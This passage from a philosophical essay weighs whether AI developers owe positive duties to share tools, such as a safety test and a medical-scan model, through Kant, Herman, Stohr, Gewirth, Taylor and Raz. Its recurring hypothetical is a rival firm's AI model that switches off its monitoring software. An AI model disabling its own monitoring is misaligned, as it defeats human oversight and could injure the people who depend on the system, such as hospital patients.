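John Rawls read Kant's test differently, with people choosing a law behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own position in the world. Directors who didn't know whether they would be running the company or lying in a poor hospital would presumably choose a law of helping. Herman objects that this makes the duty a cautious bet again. She also thinks the veil hides information that the test needs, because people are supposed to test the policies they actually hold. The blog's author replies that the test needs only a person's general reason for holding a policy, which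 the veil need not hide.

Herman accepts that rational beings who didn't need each other would have no duty of mutual aid, although Kant's basic moral law would still apply to them. The blog's second post, *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), lists this among the difficulties of the account. It would be awkward for anyone defending a duty to share, because the more a developer could do for others, the closer it might come to having no duty to help them.

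### Humanity as an end

Kant has another argument that avoids this result. He holds that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means the capacity to set ends and find means to them. He argues that each person regards her own existence as an end, and that other people regard theirs the same way for the same reason, so she must treat their humanity as an end too.

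Kant then says that people who merely leave each other alone agree with this principle negatively. To agree with it positively, each person must further other people's ends as far as she can.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the helper will ever need help, so it would apply even to a completely self-sufficient developer. The difficult step is from negative to positive agreement. Nozick also appeals to the principle that people are ends and not merely means, but he treats it only as a limit on what people may do to each other. Kant goes further, arguing in a single sentence that another person's status as an end can't have its "total effect on me" unless I make her ends my own where possible. This is a plausible description of caring about someone as a person with purposes, but a libertarian who thinks that respect means not interfering will probably want more argument.

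### Is mutual dependence a premise about community?

Self-legislation on its own produces a duty to help only if the argument from humanity succeeds. The universal-law argument also relies on the fact that human beings depend on each other. Herman argues that this is compatible with Kant's insistence that nothing people learn from experience can contribute to the basic principle of morality, because experience can still affect which duties follow from that principle. The same law can therefore give vulnerable beings a duty that invulnerable ones lack.

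The extra premise is sometimes put in terms of community. Stohr says that Herman grounds the duty in seeing ourselves and others as members of "a community of dependent beings", and *Beneficence and Disability* similarly refers to a community of vulnerable human agents. People belong to this community because each of them could need help, even if they have never met, traded or worked on anything together. If a castaway found a stranger washed up on the same beach, she would have a duty to help him even if their countries had never had any contact.

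The premise is therefore about vulnerability, not about what a developer owes the society that educated its engineers. It is closer to the idea that all human beings belong to one community, but being human matters here only because human beings are both rational and vulnerable. No further tie is necessary, which helps anyone who thinks a firm has duties to a country it has never dealt with.

### Choosing whom to help, and how

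Kant's duty to help is imperfect because it is a duty to adopt an end, the happiness of others. Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that a law that prescribes only an end cannot specify exactly how people should pursue it or how much they should do.

The philosopher Thomas Hill, whose account Stohr discusses, distinguishes three things this latitude might mean. People may have to judge whether a principle applies to their situation. They may be free to choose how to comply with it. Or they may be free to decline on a given occasion simply because they would rather do something else, provided they help on others. Hill thinks the freedom to decline sets the duty to help apart, because even strict duties leave room for judgment and a choice of method.

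Other Kantians disagree. Wilson (2017), in *Balancing commitments*, reports that Herman and Jens Timmermann reject exceptions based on self-interest and think that only other moral grounds, such as an indirect duty to look after one's own happiness, can limit the duty. On Hill's view, a developer that regularly helps others could turn down a hospital because it would rather sponsor a museum, but Herman and Timmermann would expect it to have a moral reason.

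Kant also restricts how people may help. Since the end is other people's happiness, the helper must follow their idea of happiness, not her own. Kant makes exceptions for young children and the insane, but otherwise he denies that anyone can do a person good by forcing a gift on him. Baron and Fahmy add that nobody has to support immoral ends. A helper may also refuse to provide something that she doubts will make the other person happy, unless that person has a right to it.

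Herman goes further in *Challenges of Beneficence*, shifting the focus from need to engaging with a person's ends and proposing three duties of assistance instead of one. If a health ministry asks for nurses and a developer sends it a chatbot, it isn't clear that the developer has helped. The developer is free to decline to pay for the nurses, but it can't fulfil its duty with a gift the ministry doesn't want.

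### Walking past one person

This latitude leads to what Stohr calls the problem of obligatory aid. A driver finds the unconscious man while hurrying home to go to the theatre. If helping is optional on any given occasion, it seems that she may drive on. But driving on would plainly be wrong, even if she had already stopped for three other people that day.

Herman's solution is to separate a strict duty of mutual aid from ordinary kindness. Helping a stranger change a tyre is normally a kindness, and so optional. But if the stranger is on the way to hospital, helping meets a true need and becomes obligatory. Having helped someone yesterday doesn't excuse the helper. Only a true need of her own would excuse her, and Herman gives her other losses no moral weight.

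Stohr doubts that "true need" is precise enough to separate the two. Basic literacy is probably a true need and advanced calculus is not, but many cases fall in between. Herman's rule may also demand too much. A wealthy surgeon who volunteers in a poor country for two weeks could hardly ever justify going home, because there would always be more patients to save. Yet helping can be obligatory even when no true need is at stake. A man standing next to the buttons in a lift ought to hold the doors for a group of elderly people, even if they could easily take the next one.

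Stohr instead keeps a single duty with two parts. People have a wide duty to help on some occasions, and a strict duty never to be indifferent to others as people who set ends. They can usually avoid indifference in many ways, including by refusing politely. But sometimes helping is the only way, and then it is obligatory. Whether it is the only way depends on factors such as how urgent the need is, how much the helper would have to give up, and whether anyone else is likely to step in.

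The surgeon may therefore go home after doing her part. But if one last patient is in the waiting room, Stohr thinks the surgeon should operate if she possibly can, perhaps even delaying her flight. Stohr also considers whether a person could sincerely apologise for not helping. A man with a baby in one arm and heavy packages in the other can sincerely apologise for not holding the lift, but nobody can do so for letting a stranger die because of dinner plans.

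*A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?* (2019) offers a simpler explanation of why emergencies matter. Distress helps establish the duty to help, so Kantians have no reason to treat an emergency as just another opportunity to help.

Stohr's account fits these cases better than Herman's, but it relies heavily on which expectations of help are reasonable, and asking that may be just another way of asking when people have a duty to help. The account is also easy to abuse. Stohr (2023) argues in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty* that rich people's indifference to the global poor results partly from vice, as self-love and self-conceit interfere with their moral commitments. Managers who stand to gain from keeping a model to themselves are probably not the best judges of whether their company has done enough.

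### When dependence becomes a matter of right

None of this entitles anyone to force a developer to help, because Kantian beneficence must be voluntary. But Kant doubted that what rich people give to the poor always counts as beneficence. As Baron and Fahmy explain, he thought that inequalities of wealth came mostly from unjust government, so an apparent gift may be closer to repaying a debt.

Varden (2006), in *Kant and Dependency Relations*, sets out a separate Kantian view that some kinds of dependence raise questions of enforceable right. In Kant's political philosophy, a person is free if nobody else's arbitrary choice determines which ends she can pursue with her own means. Need alone gives nobody an enforceable claim on another person's property. But someone with no means can pursue her ends only if a private person decides to hire her or give her something, so her freedom depends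 on that person's choice. The state is partly responsible, because it reserves the use of force to itself. Varden concludes that a legitimate state must guarantee relief for the poor and may tax the rich to pay for it, although no private person may take the money. Many Kant scholars deny that his political philosophy has such economic implications.

Varden's argument would more easily justify taxing a developer than making it give away a model. It also concerns what a state owes its own people, so a hospital in another country could not rely on it without further argument. The argument might be stronger if people could no longer work, study or get medical treatment without one company's permission. Their dependence on that company would then be a reason for public rules on access, even if the company was generous.

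### The safety test and the medical scans

Kant's argument comes close to establishing a strict duty for the firm with the safety test to share it. A model that switches off its monitoring software could seriously injure people, and the firm's directors can't rule out being bystanders when another company's model fails. They therefore could not will that every company keep such tests to itself. The need is also urgent, and the rival has no other source for the test.

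The firm would lose a competitive advantage, but that advantage isn't a true need, so Herman would give the loss no weight if lives were at stake. Stohr would give it some weight, though probably not enough to justify silence. The firm could still choose how to help, by handing over the test, running it on the rival's model, or explaining the fault clearly enough for the rival to fix it. If the fault would only annoy customers, the firm would have a better case for keeping its advantage.

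The firm whose model reads medical scans is more like the surgeon. On Herman's 1984 account, it would have to keep serving hospitals until its own true needs were in danger, and those needs are hard to identify. Stohr's account is more plausible here. The firm must treat the patients' lives as a reason to act, so a policy of ignoring poor hospitals would be wrong. But it may decide how many hospitals to serve and for how long, or offer money instead. It does not have to release the weights, because a duty to further other people's ends gives nobody a claim to a tool for designing pathogens. The firm would have much less freedom if one hospital sent it a few urgent scans that no other model or doctor could read, because it would then be like the surgeon with the last patient in the waiting room.

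## Gewirth's argument from agency to positive rights, and the libertarian version

Kant's duty to help leaves people some choice about whom to help, and it gives those in need no right to demand help. Alan Gewirth, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought that people do have this right, and that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that they do, even a company director who cares about nobody else. If he was right, a duty to share could follow from the developer's own agency. But his student Roger Pilon started from much the same argument and used it to defend limited government.

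### From acting to having rights

Gewirth's main statement of the argument is his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarises it in the first person, because each step is something that an agent must accept from her own point of view. The steps are roughly these:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I hold to be good. "Good" means only that I think it worth achieving, so the burglar's purpose counts too.
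2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
3. I must claim rights to them.
4. My ground for claiming these rights is only that I am an agent with purposes.
5. I must therefore grant the same rights to all other agents.

Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Violence, coercion and deception can take it away. It doesn't include property, which Gewirth treats as part of well-being.

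The result is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each agent to "act in accord with the generic rights of your recipients" as well as her own. Her recipients are the people her actions affect. Generic rights are rights to the freedom and well-being that agents need for every kind of action.

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends step 3 by arguing that denying it contradicts step 2. Suppose I say that I have no right to well-being. I must then deny that other people ought at least to refrain from taking it away. If they may take it away, it is permissible for me to be without it. But I accepted in step 2 that I must have it. Gewirth calls the right at this stage "prudential" because I base it on my own needs, not on concern for others. It becomes a moral right only in step 5.

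Step 4 prevents people from claiming these rights on a narrower ground than agency. If an engineer claimed them because she is talented, she would have to accept that she would not have them without her talent. But according to step 3, every agent must claim them, talented or not.

In "Resurrecting Rights," a review of the book in *Reason*, the libertarian philosopher Jeffrey Paul objects that the argument shows only which rights people implicitly claim, not which rights they have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that Gewirth proves only what rational agents must believe about rights, but adds that nobody could have a better reason to respect a right than being unable to deny it consistently. That seems a fair reply, because a developer that could not refuse help without contradicting itself would gain little by pointing out that the argument proves only that it must believe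 it has the duty.

### Three levels of well-being

Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher and longtime defender of Gewirth, explains the levels of well-being in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011).

- *Basic well-being* consists of what people need in order to act at all, such as life, health, mental balance, food and shelter.
- *Nonsubtractive well-being* consists of what they need to keep their capacity for action from shrinking. Theft, broken promises, slander and dangerous working conditions all damage it. Beyleveld includes access to accurate information.
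- *Additive well-being* consists of what they need to increase that capacity, such as education, income, self-esteem and opportunities to learn new skills.

When two people's rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whichever good is more necessary for action. A passer-by must ruin her clothes to save a drowning child, and a state may tax the wealthy to pay for poor people's basic healthcare.

### From not interfering to helping

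Gewirth's principle requires people not to interfere with others' freedom and well-being, and also to help those who can't secure these goods alone, if they can do so at "no comparable cost" to themselves. Summaries of the argument often state step 3 as a claim to non-interference only.

In Gewirth's standard example, Carr, an excellent swimmer, is lying in the sun on a deserted beach near his motorboat, which has a long rope attached. He sees Davis struggling in deep water and shouting for help, but he doesn't want to bother, and Davis drowns. Gewirth thinks Carr has failed in a moral duty, even though he did not interfere with Davis.

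According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refusing to help in such a case amounts to denying that everyone has equal rights. This explanation isn't enough by itself, because if Carr and Davis had equal rights only against interference, Carr could lie in the sun instead of helping without denying Davis any right.

A better explanation starts from Gewirth's statement that others ought "at least" to refrain from interfering, which leaves room for them to owe more. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld denies that Gewirth tried to derive positive rights from negative ones. He blames this misreading on the layout of *Reason and Morality*, where Gewirth argues for positive rights in a section on applying his principle instead of the section that justifies it.

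In his own reconstruction, Beyleveld imagines an agent, Albert, who needs certain conditions in order to act. Albert will lose them if another agent, Brenda, takes them away, or if he can't keep them on his own and Brenda doesn't help. Beyleveld concludes that because Albert needs these conditions, he must claim a right to Brenda's help as well as a right against her interference.

Gewirth's argument for step 3 supports this conclusion if we replace non-interference with help. Suppose I can't secure my well-being alone, and I deny that anyone ought to help me. Then other people may leave me without it, so it is permissible for me to lack something I must have, which is the same contradiction as before. Davis needs air just as much if nobody throws him a rope as if somebody holds him under.

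Beyleveld adds that Albert can release Brenda from her duty. She may not force help on him if he objects. But his silence doesn't release her if he can't ask for help, for example because he is unconscious.

### How much a helper must give up

The "no comparable cost" condition follows from the equality of rights in step 5. Brenda has the same rights as Albert, so he can't require her to give up something she needs as much as he needs her help. Beyleveld says she need not help if doing so would conflict with comparable or more important conditions of her own agency.

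Carr's case doesn't show where the limit lies, because he would lose almost nothing by throwing a rope. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, tries to make the condition more exact. If only losing one's own life counted as comparable to a stranger's death, a rescuer might have to accept permanent paralysis to save the stranger, which Bauhn thinks is far too demanding. He excuses rescuers from any total and permanent loss of a capacity that agents need in general, such as sight, the use of their limbs or the ability to concentrate, but requires them to accept limited and temporary losses. For example, an opera singer has to pull a drowning man out of the water even if she catches a cold and can't sing for a while. If nobody can tell whether a loss would be temporary, Bauhn leaves the decision to the rescuer.

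This works better for injuries than for money. A company that pays for thousands of rescues never gets the money back, but nobody goes blind as a result. Applied literally, Bauhn's test would require the company to keep paying until its employees or owners began to lack necessities. That is nearly as demanding as Herman's rule that only a person's own true needs excuse her from meeting someone else's.

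But Bauhn also limits who has to help. If a child is drowning and her parents, a lifeguard or the person who pushed her in are present, they have the primary duty to save her. A passer-by has what Bauhn calls a "duty of necessity", which applies only if the child will not survive without the passer-by's help. If those with the primary duty refuse to act, the passer-by must step in, and they are to blame for leaving the rescue to her.

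### Pilon's negative version

Pilon's *Encyclopedia of Ethics* entry *Gewirth, Alan* (1992) describes a small but important change in Gewirth's argument. In the earlier version, agents claim rights to the features that all their actions already have, namely that they are voluntary and have a purpose. Gewirth derived rights against coercion and harm from this claim. In the later version, agents claim rights to the goods that make successful action possible. Other people must then sometimes help provide those goods, and Gewirth went on to defend a "supportive state" much like a modern welfare state.

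The entry does not take a side, but Pilon's own sympathies are clearly libertarian. He wrote his doctoral thesis, Pilon (1979), under Gewirth's supervision as a theory of why government should be limited, and had largely completed it by 1976, two years before *Reason and Morality* appeared. Beyleveld lists him among the "defenders" of Gewirth who do not think the argument justifies positive rights. Pilon (2012), in *Liberty*, defines a right as an objectively justified claim that someone else has an obligation "to do or not do something". That definition allows for positive rights, so the case against them has to come from the nature of action.

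A libertarian could make that case as follows. When I act, I am already choosing and pursuing a purpose. I can go on doing so as long as nobody stops me, so my action commits me to claiming only non-interference. Gewirth's principle is also about how agents treat their recipients, and Carr does nothing to Davis. Finally, making Carr help would interfere with his freedom. Paul makes a similar point in Reason. He thinks that Gewirth confuses a right to the means of well-being with a more basic right, the freedom to create those means, and that enforcing the first inevitably violates the second.

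The premises of the earlier version support Pilon's reading. If I claim only the features that my action already has, a person who merely fails to help me takes none of them away. But it is odd to claim only those features, because an agent values her freedom of choice as something she needs to achieve her purposes, and she has the same reason to value food. A starving person whom nobody has coerced will soon be unable to act. Once the argument rests on what agents need, as it does in step 2, nothing in its premises restricts agents to rights against interference.

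A libertarian could add a premise that people are responsible only for what they do, not for what they allow to happen. Many people believe something like this, but it doesn't follow from the idea of agency. The point about recipients is weaker. If Davis's need gives him a right to Carr's help, he doesn't lose that right because Carr has so far left him alone.

Paul's worry about freedom is more serious, since a duty to help does restrict the helper. But a duty not to steal also restricts people, so restricting freedom isn't enough to make a duty unjustified. Gewirth would compare what each person stands to lose. Davis's life is far more necessary for action than Carr's afternoon in the sun. The same comparison would not justify forcing Carr to patrol the beach for the rest of his life, because he would lose much of his freedom.

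Gewirth's reading therefore fits the later premises better than Pilon's. This helps a defender of positive duties only if step 3 is sound, which many philosophers doubt.

### Can an agent need something without claiming a right to it?

Suppose two castaways have enough water to keep only one of them alive. Each must have the water, and each may fight for it. But neither has to believe that the other does wrong by drinking it. It seems someone can think "I must have this" without thinking "you ought to leave it to me".

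The philosopher Martin Golding raised a version of this objection. He imagined an amoralist, a self-interested agent who doesn't use the language of rights. This agent neither claims a right to well-being nor agrees that others may take it from him, so Gewirth can't show that he contradicts himself.

Gewirth calls this a "very acute" point and says he had already raised it against himself. He answers that even the amoralist has to use the word "ought". If something threatens the amoralist's life and only one action will save him, he must think that he ought to take that action. He must then think that he ought to be free to take it, and so that other people ought not to stop him. Because he needs this freedom to remain an agent, he must also think that they owe it to him, or in other words that he has a right to it.

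The doubtful step in Gewirth's argument is from "I ought to be free to do this" to "other people ought not to stop me". A castaway's thirst gives him a reason to drink, but it doesn't obviously give the other castaway a reason to let him. Gewirth replies that people can make a claim without expecting others to accept it, as slaves did when they claimed freedom from their masters. This is true, but slaves could appeal to justice, whereas the amoralist can appeal only to his own needs.

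Bernard Williams's influential version of the objection concerns the later step from my rights to yours. If I claim well-being because I need it, the same reasoning would lead me to support your well-being only if I needed you to have it, and often I don't. In his retrospective, Beyleveld answers that critics have misunderstood the role of need. An agent's needs determine which goods she must claim, he says, but she must claim them because she would otherwise fail to understand what it is to be an agent, and that understanding applies to every agent.

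This reply is ingenious, but it probably won't satisfy someone who shares Williams's doubt. A person can understand that others are agents with the same needs and still ask why their needs should matter to her.

Beyleveld's 2011 article also offers a less ambitious argument, which avoids the disputed steps:

1. Albert ought to protect the conditions of his own agency, unless he is willing to let his ability to act suffer.
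2. Albert treats Brenda's need for those conditions as if it were his own.
3. He therefore ought to protect her conditions too, unless she objects. This includes helping her when she can't manage alone.

The second premise assumes complete impartiality. Beyleveld argues that people who accept the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes all human beings as equal in dignity and rights, are already committed to this premise, rather than trying to derive it from agency here. A libertarian might reply that equality requires only equal protection from interference. But she would want help if she were drowning, so on that view she isn't treating other people's needs as she treats her own.

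The less ambitious argument is much more convincing, but it needs the extra premise that other people's needs matter as much as one's own. A developer that denied this would be taking an ugly position, but it wouldn't be contradicting itself, so agency alone probably doesn't establish a positive duty. Adding impartiality does establish one, and the duty then includes help as well as restraint.

### The safety test and the medical scans

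Whether the firm must share its safety test depends largely on what its rival's model could do after switching off its monitoring software. If the model controls drug pumps in a hospital, the fault threatens patients' lives, which are part of basic well-being. Only the firm can protect the patients, and its lost sales would not be comparable to their deaths, so its position is like Carr's.

Suppose instead that the model would delete customers' files or give them false information. This would damage their nonsubtractive well-being. Gewirth's rule for rescuers mentions only "basic harms", so it doesn't cover this case, although his general principle plausibly does. The firm would lose income, which is an additive good, so the customers would probably still have the stronger claim. If the fault merely made the model a worse tutor, both sides would lose additive goods, and the firm would have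 a reasonable case for keeping the test to itself.

In each version, the right to be helped belongs to the people the fault endangers. Wanting a better product doesn't give the rival that right. It also can't release the firm from its duty. If the rival's managers said they would rather not know about the fault, the firm would still have to protect the patients, perhaps by warning the hospital.

The patients who need their scans read also have a claim based on basic well-being, but the firm may not be the only one able to help them. Bauhn points out that usually nobody can show that particular people will starve unless one particular donor pays. A firm with the only suitable model is more like a lone rescuer on a beach than an ordinary donor. If another company has an equally good model, or someone else can pay for enough doctors, the firm's help is useful but not necessary.

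Gewirth would also ask what the patients' own government could do. He thought people must provide for themselves where they can before asking others for help, and he and Beyleveld both assign many positive duties mainly to states and other institutions. Gewirth preferred help that lets people support themselves, which is a reason for the firm to train local doctors as well as offer a free service that it might later withdraw. None of this excuses the firm if the government can't act and patients will die in the meantime.

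If the patients have a right to the firm's help, the firm has less discretion than under Kant's duty. In *Private Philanthropy and Positive Rights*, Gewirth (1987) asks whether philanthropists have a right to give away their wealth as they choose. On his theory, the firm would not be justified in turning the hospitals down merely because it preferred another cause. The patients would still have no claim to the model's weights, as under Kant's duty, because they only need their scans read.

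### Is access to advanced AI a necessary good?

For Gewirth, a necessary good is one that people need whatever their purposes are. Access to advanced AI isn't yet a basic good of this kind, because people can stay alive, stay healthy and pursue most purposes without it. It fits better under additive well-being, since it can help people learn skills and find new information. This gives them some claim to it, but a weaker one than their claim to food or medical care. The claim is to an adequate way of learning, which need not be the newest model from a particular company.

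The patients in the poor country have a more urgent need for AI, because a model that reads scans may be their only way of getting medical care. Beyleveld's theory can easily accommodate this. He warns against describing the necessary goods too specifically, because what people need to secure them depends on their biology and the resources available. Peanuts are a healthy food for most people but can kill someone with an allergy. Similarly, a model can be necessary for one patient's health and irrelevant to another's.

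Paul considers this kind of variation a weakness. He argues that if people have a right to well-being, then a death from smallpox was morally neutral in the fifteenth century, but today it would mean that those with the vaccine had violated someone's rights. He contrasts this with murder, which was the same injustice 2,000 years ago as it is now.

But the right itself needn't have changed. People in both centuries could have had a right to whatever help others could give without a comparable loss to themselves, and in the fifteenth century nobody had a vaccine to give. Negative duties vary in the same way. The duty not to endanger others now requires drivers to check their brakes, which it couldn't require before vehicles had brakes. The vaccine example therefore supports the view that a new technology can create a new duty for its owner, at least if the owner has doses to spare.

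Access to AI could also become necessary for people in general, much as literacy did. An illiterate farmer is at little disadvantage in a village where nobody reads, but at a serious one once contracts, medicine labels and job applications are in writing. Something similar would happen if banks, courts and employers replaced their staff with systems that people couldn't deal with effectively without an AI system of their own. People without one would lose abilities they used to have, so access would be part of nonsubtractive well-being. It would become part of basic well-being if they could no longer get food or medical treatment without it. Even then, a particular developer would have to provide access only if people had no other adequate way of getting it.

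Some organisations could reach this point much sooner. A hospital whose attackers use a powerful model may need a similar one, or a tool built with one, to stay as safe as it was before. Its patients might then have a claim based on basic well-being, even while most people could still manage well without AI.

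## Whether autonomy already commits a person to a community

Gewirth's argument from agency seems to need one more premise, that other people's needs matter as much as one's own. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that people who claim a right to run their own lives have already accepted something like this. He thinks they must also support the sort of society in which people learn to run their lives. The American bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt held nearly the opposite view, that people who share no morality owe each other only the help they have agreed to give.

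### Taylor's argument in "Atomism"

Taylor's 1979 essay "Atomism" is aimed mainly at Nozick. Atomism is his name for the view that people could become rational, responsible and autonomous without living in a society. He thinks theories like Nozick's depend on this view, because they give each person rights from the outset and treat duties to a society as something people take on later, mostly by consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the wider idea, that obligations and political authority should rest on a self-governing individual considered apart from her culture, as mainly a product of the Enlightenment.

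The philosopher James Nickel examines Taylor's argument in *Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?* (1989). As he presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have rights to important liberties because they have a capacity for autonomy, and this capacity has great worth.
2. Anyone who affirms its worth must accept that people ought to develop it, in themselves and in others.
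3. Most people can develop it only in a certain kind of social and political environment.
4. Anyone who bases rights on autonomy must therefore accept a duty to belong to, support and obey the institutions that create this environment.

Taylor uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to conceive of alternatives and work out what one really wants, which is more than free choice. A farmer's son who has never imagined any life but his father's may be free to leave, but he has not developed much of this ability.

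Taylor supports the second premise by asking how someone could affirm a capacity and not care whether anybody has it. Suppose a woman believes in religious freedom because she thinks it is valuable for people to form their own convictions. Then she should also think she ought to form some of her own, and not let fear or money lead her to profess what she doesn't believe. She should want other people to be able to do the same.

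The third premise comes from Taylor's account of how people grow up. Nobody is born with the idea of being someone who makes up her own mind. A child learns it from people who treat her that way, and from a common life that recognises the worth of individual choice. Taylor adds that parents can't teach it alone, because they learned it from a whole civilisation, including its universities, law courts, newspapers and laboratories.

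Charles Taylor concludes that free people who value their freedom have "an obligation to complete, restore, or sustain the society" that makes it possible. A Swedish essay, *Charles Taylor och den sociala tesen* (1997), distinguishes this duty from the claim, which it also attributes to Taylor, that the state should promote the values its citizens share. The duty does not entail the claim about the state, because people could be obliged to keep their universities going without wanting a government to tell them what to value.

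Taylor's argument relies on dependence, but it doesn't have to be about repaying a debt. A person who values autonomy has a reason to support schools because future children will need them, and this is true even of an immigrant who was educated elsewhere. What a developer owes for the knowledge it has received is a separate question.

### How much society does autonomy need?

Only the third premise is a factual claim, and in a weak form it is hard to dispute. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak, let alone to reflect on their convictions. According to Sadian (2009), in *Arguing from Identity*, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka agrees with Taylor about this and thinks no prominent liberal would deny it. Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, for example, accept that freedom depends on just institutions that people must actively defend. Nozick may be an exception. *Charles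 Taylor och den sociala tesen* cites similar replies from Simon Caney and Allen Buchanan, but argues that Taylor's thesis is much stronger than it first appears and is incompatible with liberalism.

Taylor needs a stronger claim because he wants to support particular institutions. He suggests that anyone who cares about autonomy has reason to give allegiance to representative democracy, and may even need to take political action to protect a culture with the right "moral tone". Nickel doubts that people need a society with a particular moral tone to reach the threshold of autonomy that matters for the argument.

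His doubt seems well founded. Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet dissidents formed strong convictions of their own in a state that punished them for it. If they had enough autonomy to have rights, many kinds of society can produce that much autonomy, including some that nobody has a duty to support. Taylor could set the threshold higher, so that only people from open and democratic societies usually reach it. But then most people in history would have fallen short, and a theory that bases rights on autonomy would have trouble explaining why they had rights.

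Taylor can avoid this difficulty by basing rights on people's potential for autonomy, which a child in a dictatorship has as much as any other. Free institutions would then matter because they help people realise more of that potential. This view is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the second premise again. Taylor must show that people ought to develop autonomy well beyond the minimum, and no fact about how children grow up can establish that.

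### From valuing a capacity to supporting it

A libertarian could reject the argument at the start by denying that rights depend on the worth of any capacity. She might say that freedom is simply the absence of interference, and that people own themselves even if they never work out what they want.

Taylor replies that nobody really thinks of freedom this way. In "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty", a companion essay, he compares Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights. If freedom depended only on how often other people get in one's way, Albania might count as freer. Hardly anyone believes that, because worship matters to people's lives in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not. Taylor also points out that fear or spite can stop people from doing what they most want, even when nobody is in their way.

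This is a good argument against measuring freedom by counting obstacles. It is less effective against someone who bases rights on self-ownership, since she can agree that some liberties matter more than others and still deny that people's rights depend on how well they can reflect on their lives. But Nozick cannot easily make this reply. He suggests in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* that people have rights because they can shape their lives according to some overall plan, which is close to Taylor's starting point.

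Nozick would instead resist the second premise. He treats rights as limits on how people may act, not as goals to pursue. Someone can believe that human life is so valuable that nobody may kill, without believing that she ought to have as many children as possible. Likewise, she can refuse to interfere with anyone's autonomy without believing that she ought to produce more of it.

But complete indifference would be strange. Suppose a new disease, which nobody caused, began to leave children unable ever to form convictions of their own. Anyone who respects people's choices because the capacity for choice is so valuable must think there is some reason to find a cure. So Taylor can show that people who base rights on autonomy have a reason to foster it. He has not shown how strong this reason is compared with their other purposes, or that anyone may force them to act on it.

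Sadian objects that people who value autonomy could support a society merely as a means to private ends. Someone might pay her taxes scrupulously, or join a movement for civil liberties, only because this protects a life she enjoys. Her commitment would weaken as soon as she no longer needed the protection. Similarly, an AI developer might fund university departments because it hires their graduates, and stop once its own systems could do the graduates' work. Taylor answers that people's identities are so bound up with a whole culture that their debt to it is unconditional, but Sadian thinks "Atomism" does little to defend this claim.

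A better answer, which Gewirth would give, is that if the capacity is valuable in her, it is valuable in everyone else who has it. But this makes the argument depend on impartiality, as his did. It also does not rule out free riding. A company could sincerely want good schools and courts while leaving others to pay for them, because its own contribution would rarely decide whether they survive. To criticise the company, Taylor would have to say that it is failing to do its fair share, which adds fairness as a premise.

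The final step, to belonging and obedience, raises another difficulty. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligation*, A. John Simmons argues that an account of political obligation must explain why a person is bound to her own country in particular. Nickel cites this requirement and a stronger version by Alasdair MacIntyre, who says that people who champion their nation only because it stands for a great ideal aren't really patriots, since the ideal gives foreigners just as much reason to support it.

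Taylor's argument has the same limitation. If courts and universities matter because they help people become autonomous, a Canadian has a reason to support Norway's as well as Canada's. She may have a stronger reason to help a country that has hardly any of these institutions. The argument is therefore a poor defence of political allegiance, but it is more promising as a defence of duties to strangers, including people in countries where a developer has never done business.

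### What Taylor's conclusion would ask of a developer

If Taylor's argument succeeded, a developer would have to help maintain the institutions that form autonomous people. It could do so by paying its taxes, funding schools or supporting independent research. It would also have a reason not to weaken those institutions, for instance by selling a tutor that did pupils' thinking for them. None of this requires it to hand over a model, because a country can have good schools, honest courts and a free press without any particular company's software.

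The duty might include giving an institution access to a model when it could no longer do its work otherwise. Suppose a court has to decide whether a firm's model unfairly rejected a job applicant. If the court's experts can't test the model, the judges have to take the firm's word for what it does. A firm that cared about the courts would let the experts test it, though they could probably do so on the firm's own machines without receiving a copy of the weights.

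In the example of the two rival firms, much depends on where the faulty model will operate. If a country's courts or schools relied on a model that can switch off its monitoring software, the fault would seriously threaten them, and Taylor's argument would give the other firm a reason to share its test. If the model only managed a warehouse, the fault could still injure workers, but this has little to do with how people become autonomous. The argument also fits the hospital example poorly. People who die of a treatable illness lose their autonomy, but their deaths are terrible whether or not anyone thinks hospitals teach people to choose.

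### Raz on having enough to choose from

Joseph Raz, whose theory of rights van der Vossen uses to defend property, comes closer to supporting a duty to provide things. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. To be autonomous, she needs certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options.

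Raz gives two examples of people who lack adequate options. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food to survive but can decide only things like when to eat, sleep or scratch himself. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that is always hunting her, so she never has time to think about anything except staying alive. Although nobody is coercing them, neither leads an autonomous life, because the man's choices are all trivial and any of the woman's could be fatal.

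Raz therefore thinks that respecting autonomy requires much more than leaving people alone. People must help others develop the abilities an autonomous life requires, and help to create worthwhile options for them. Only the person herself can do the rest. Many options also depend on what other people do. For example, nobody can become a barrister in a country without courts.

For Raz, autonomy depends on the variety of a person's options rather than their number. He remarks that a choice among hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice. A student with one good AI tutor would gain little autonomy from being able to choose among ten more, so Raz's view gives her no claim to each new model as it appears. The patients who need their scans read are in a different position, because someone with an untreated tumour may be rather like the woman on the island, whose whole life is taken up by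 the struggle to survive. If a model could change that for a patient, anyone who accepts Raz's view has a reason to help her get treatment.

But Raz, unlike Gewirth, does not think she has a right to autonomy, because he doubts that one person's interest could oblige a whole society to arrange itself around her. On Raz's view, a developer might fail in a duty to help maintain good options without violating any particular patient's rights. His view also makes it easier to justify refusing dangerous requests, because he thinks autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of worthwhile ends. A developer who refused to help someone design a pathogen would not deprive him of anything valuable.

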